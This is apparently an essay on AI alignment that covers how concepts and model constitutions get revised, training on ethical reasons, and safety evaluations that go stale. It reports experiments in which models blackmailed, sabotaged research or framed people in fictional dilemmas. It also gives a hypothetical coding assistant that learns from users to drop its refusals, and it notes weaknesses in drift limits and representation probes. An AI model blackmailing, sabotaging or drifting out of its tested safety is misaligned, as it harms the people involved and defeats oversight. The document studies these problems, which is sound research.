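A system might avoid both dangers if its designers fixed the procedure for revising concepts and let the concepts change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) takes this approach to human preferences, which change with age, circumstances and the technology people use. It argues that designers should regulate how an AI system influences those changes, so that people would endorse them on reflection and the system doesn't manipulate anyone. But people may also revise the concepts "manipulate" and "endorse". Even Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal to treat every goal as provisional needs some standard for judging a revision.

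The content that changes may be a written document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduces a description of the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses this description in training, and it is more than twice as long as an earlier version. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a statement of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier texts had discussed different statements. A developer can therefore change a model's values by rewriting the document while keeping the training procedure the same, so whoever writes the document has a great deal of power.

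If any user could authorise a revision, the system's goals could change whenever someone insisted. The delivery system could revise its own concept of trespass to exclude flying if it needed no one else's approval. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, gives an example of a middle course. The researchers generated some of their training data with an instruction that an AI should argue openly against a rule it finds unjust but leave the final decision to humans.

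That still leaves open which humans should decide. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss analogies between Claude's constitution and constitutional law. One difference is that national constitutions usually limit who can amend them and how, while a company can replace its own document. No choice of authority is neutral either. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that men and women judge online sexual harassment differently, so any definition will match some people's judgments and conflict with others'. Astronomers still complain about the secret drafting of the 2006 definition of a planet and the small number of people who voted on it, and a definition of harassment has much greater consequences.

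### Training on reasons instead of cases

No document or set of examples can cover every situation, so it matters whether a model can apply what it has learned to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials before extra training.

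| Extra training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The researchers produced the ethical reasoning by giving extra instructions about values to the model that wrote the examples. They removed those instructions before training. The reasoning appeared in the visible answer.

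The advice data is the most interesting because it put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. It matched the result of a dataset 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

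These results support teaching reasons, but the datasets also differed in other ways. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely as the last step of preparing the advice. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training, so advice about ethical dilemmas isn't enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out misbehaviour in other situations.

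The tests used new situations, but the concepts involved, such as blackmail, meant the same thing as in training. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may also be better at judging a form of coercion that nobody has named yet. Testing that would require cases like the flight over private land, where the old concept doesn't settle the answer.

### When a safety test expires

A safety test normally examines a model whose weights no longer change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the result would no longer be valid if the model kept learning from its users. Its hypothetical example is CodeBot, a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when tested. After release, some users object to its refusals, and many of them have legitimate reasons. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies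 users, thousands of these exchanges could teach it to give in. It could also learn attack methods from security researchers, or forget its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. Any of these changes could happen without anyone acting maliciously.

The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and retesting it if it drifts further. It also suggests logging what the model learns and keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from those that change. But drift is hard to measure. Yao and colleagues showed that weights can change without affecting any output. Monitoring a model's internal representations can also mislead, because a probe's readings can invert during a single conversation. A limit on drift could also block a needed correction, because replacing a stale concept changes the model's behaviour.

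A safety test can go out of date even when the model's weights are frozen, because the result also depends on the cases the model handles and the standard testers use to judge its answers, and both can change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a frozen CodeBot trained in January would have no information about software libraries released in March. It could also pass a test of secure programming and then keep recommending a library after someone finds a serious flaw in it. A model's advice about lead in workers' blood could have met European rules in 2023 and broken them after the limit changed in 2024, even though the model stayed the same.

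A frozen model therefore needs new tests when laws, definitions or known dangers change. A model that keeps learning also needs them after its own updates. To tell which kind of change caused a failure, testers could keep a frozen copy of the model they originally tested and give both versions the same new cases, graded by current standards. If only the frozen copy fails, the world has changed and the updated version has adapted, whereas if only the updated version fails, its updates caused the failure.
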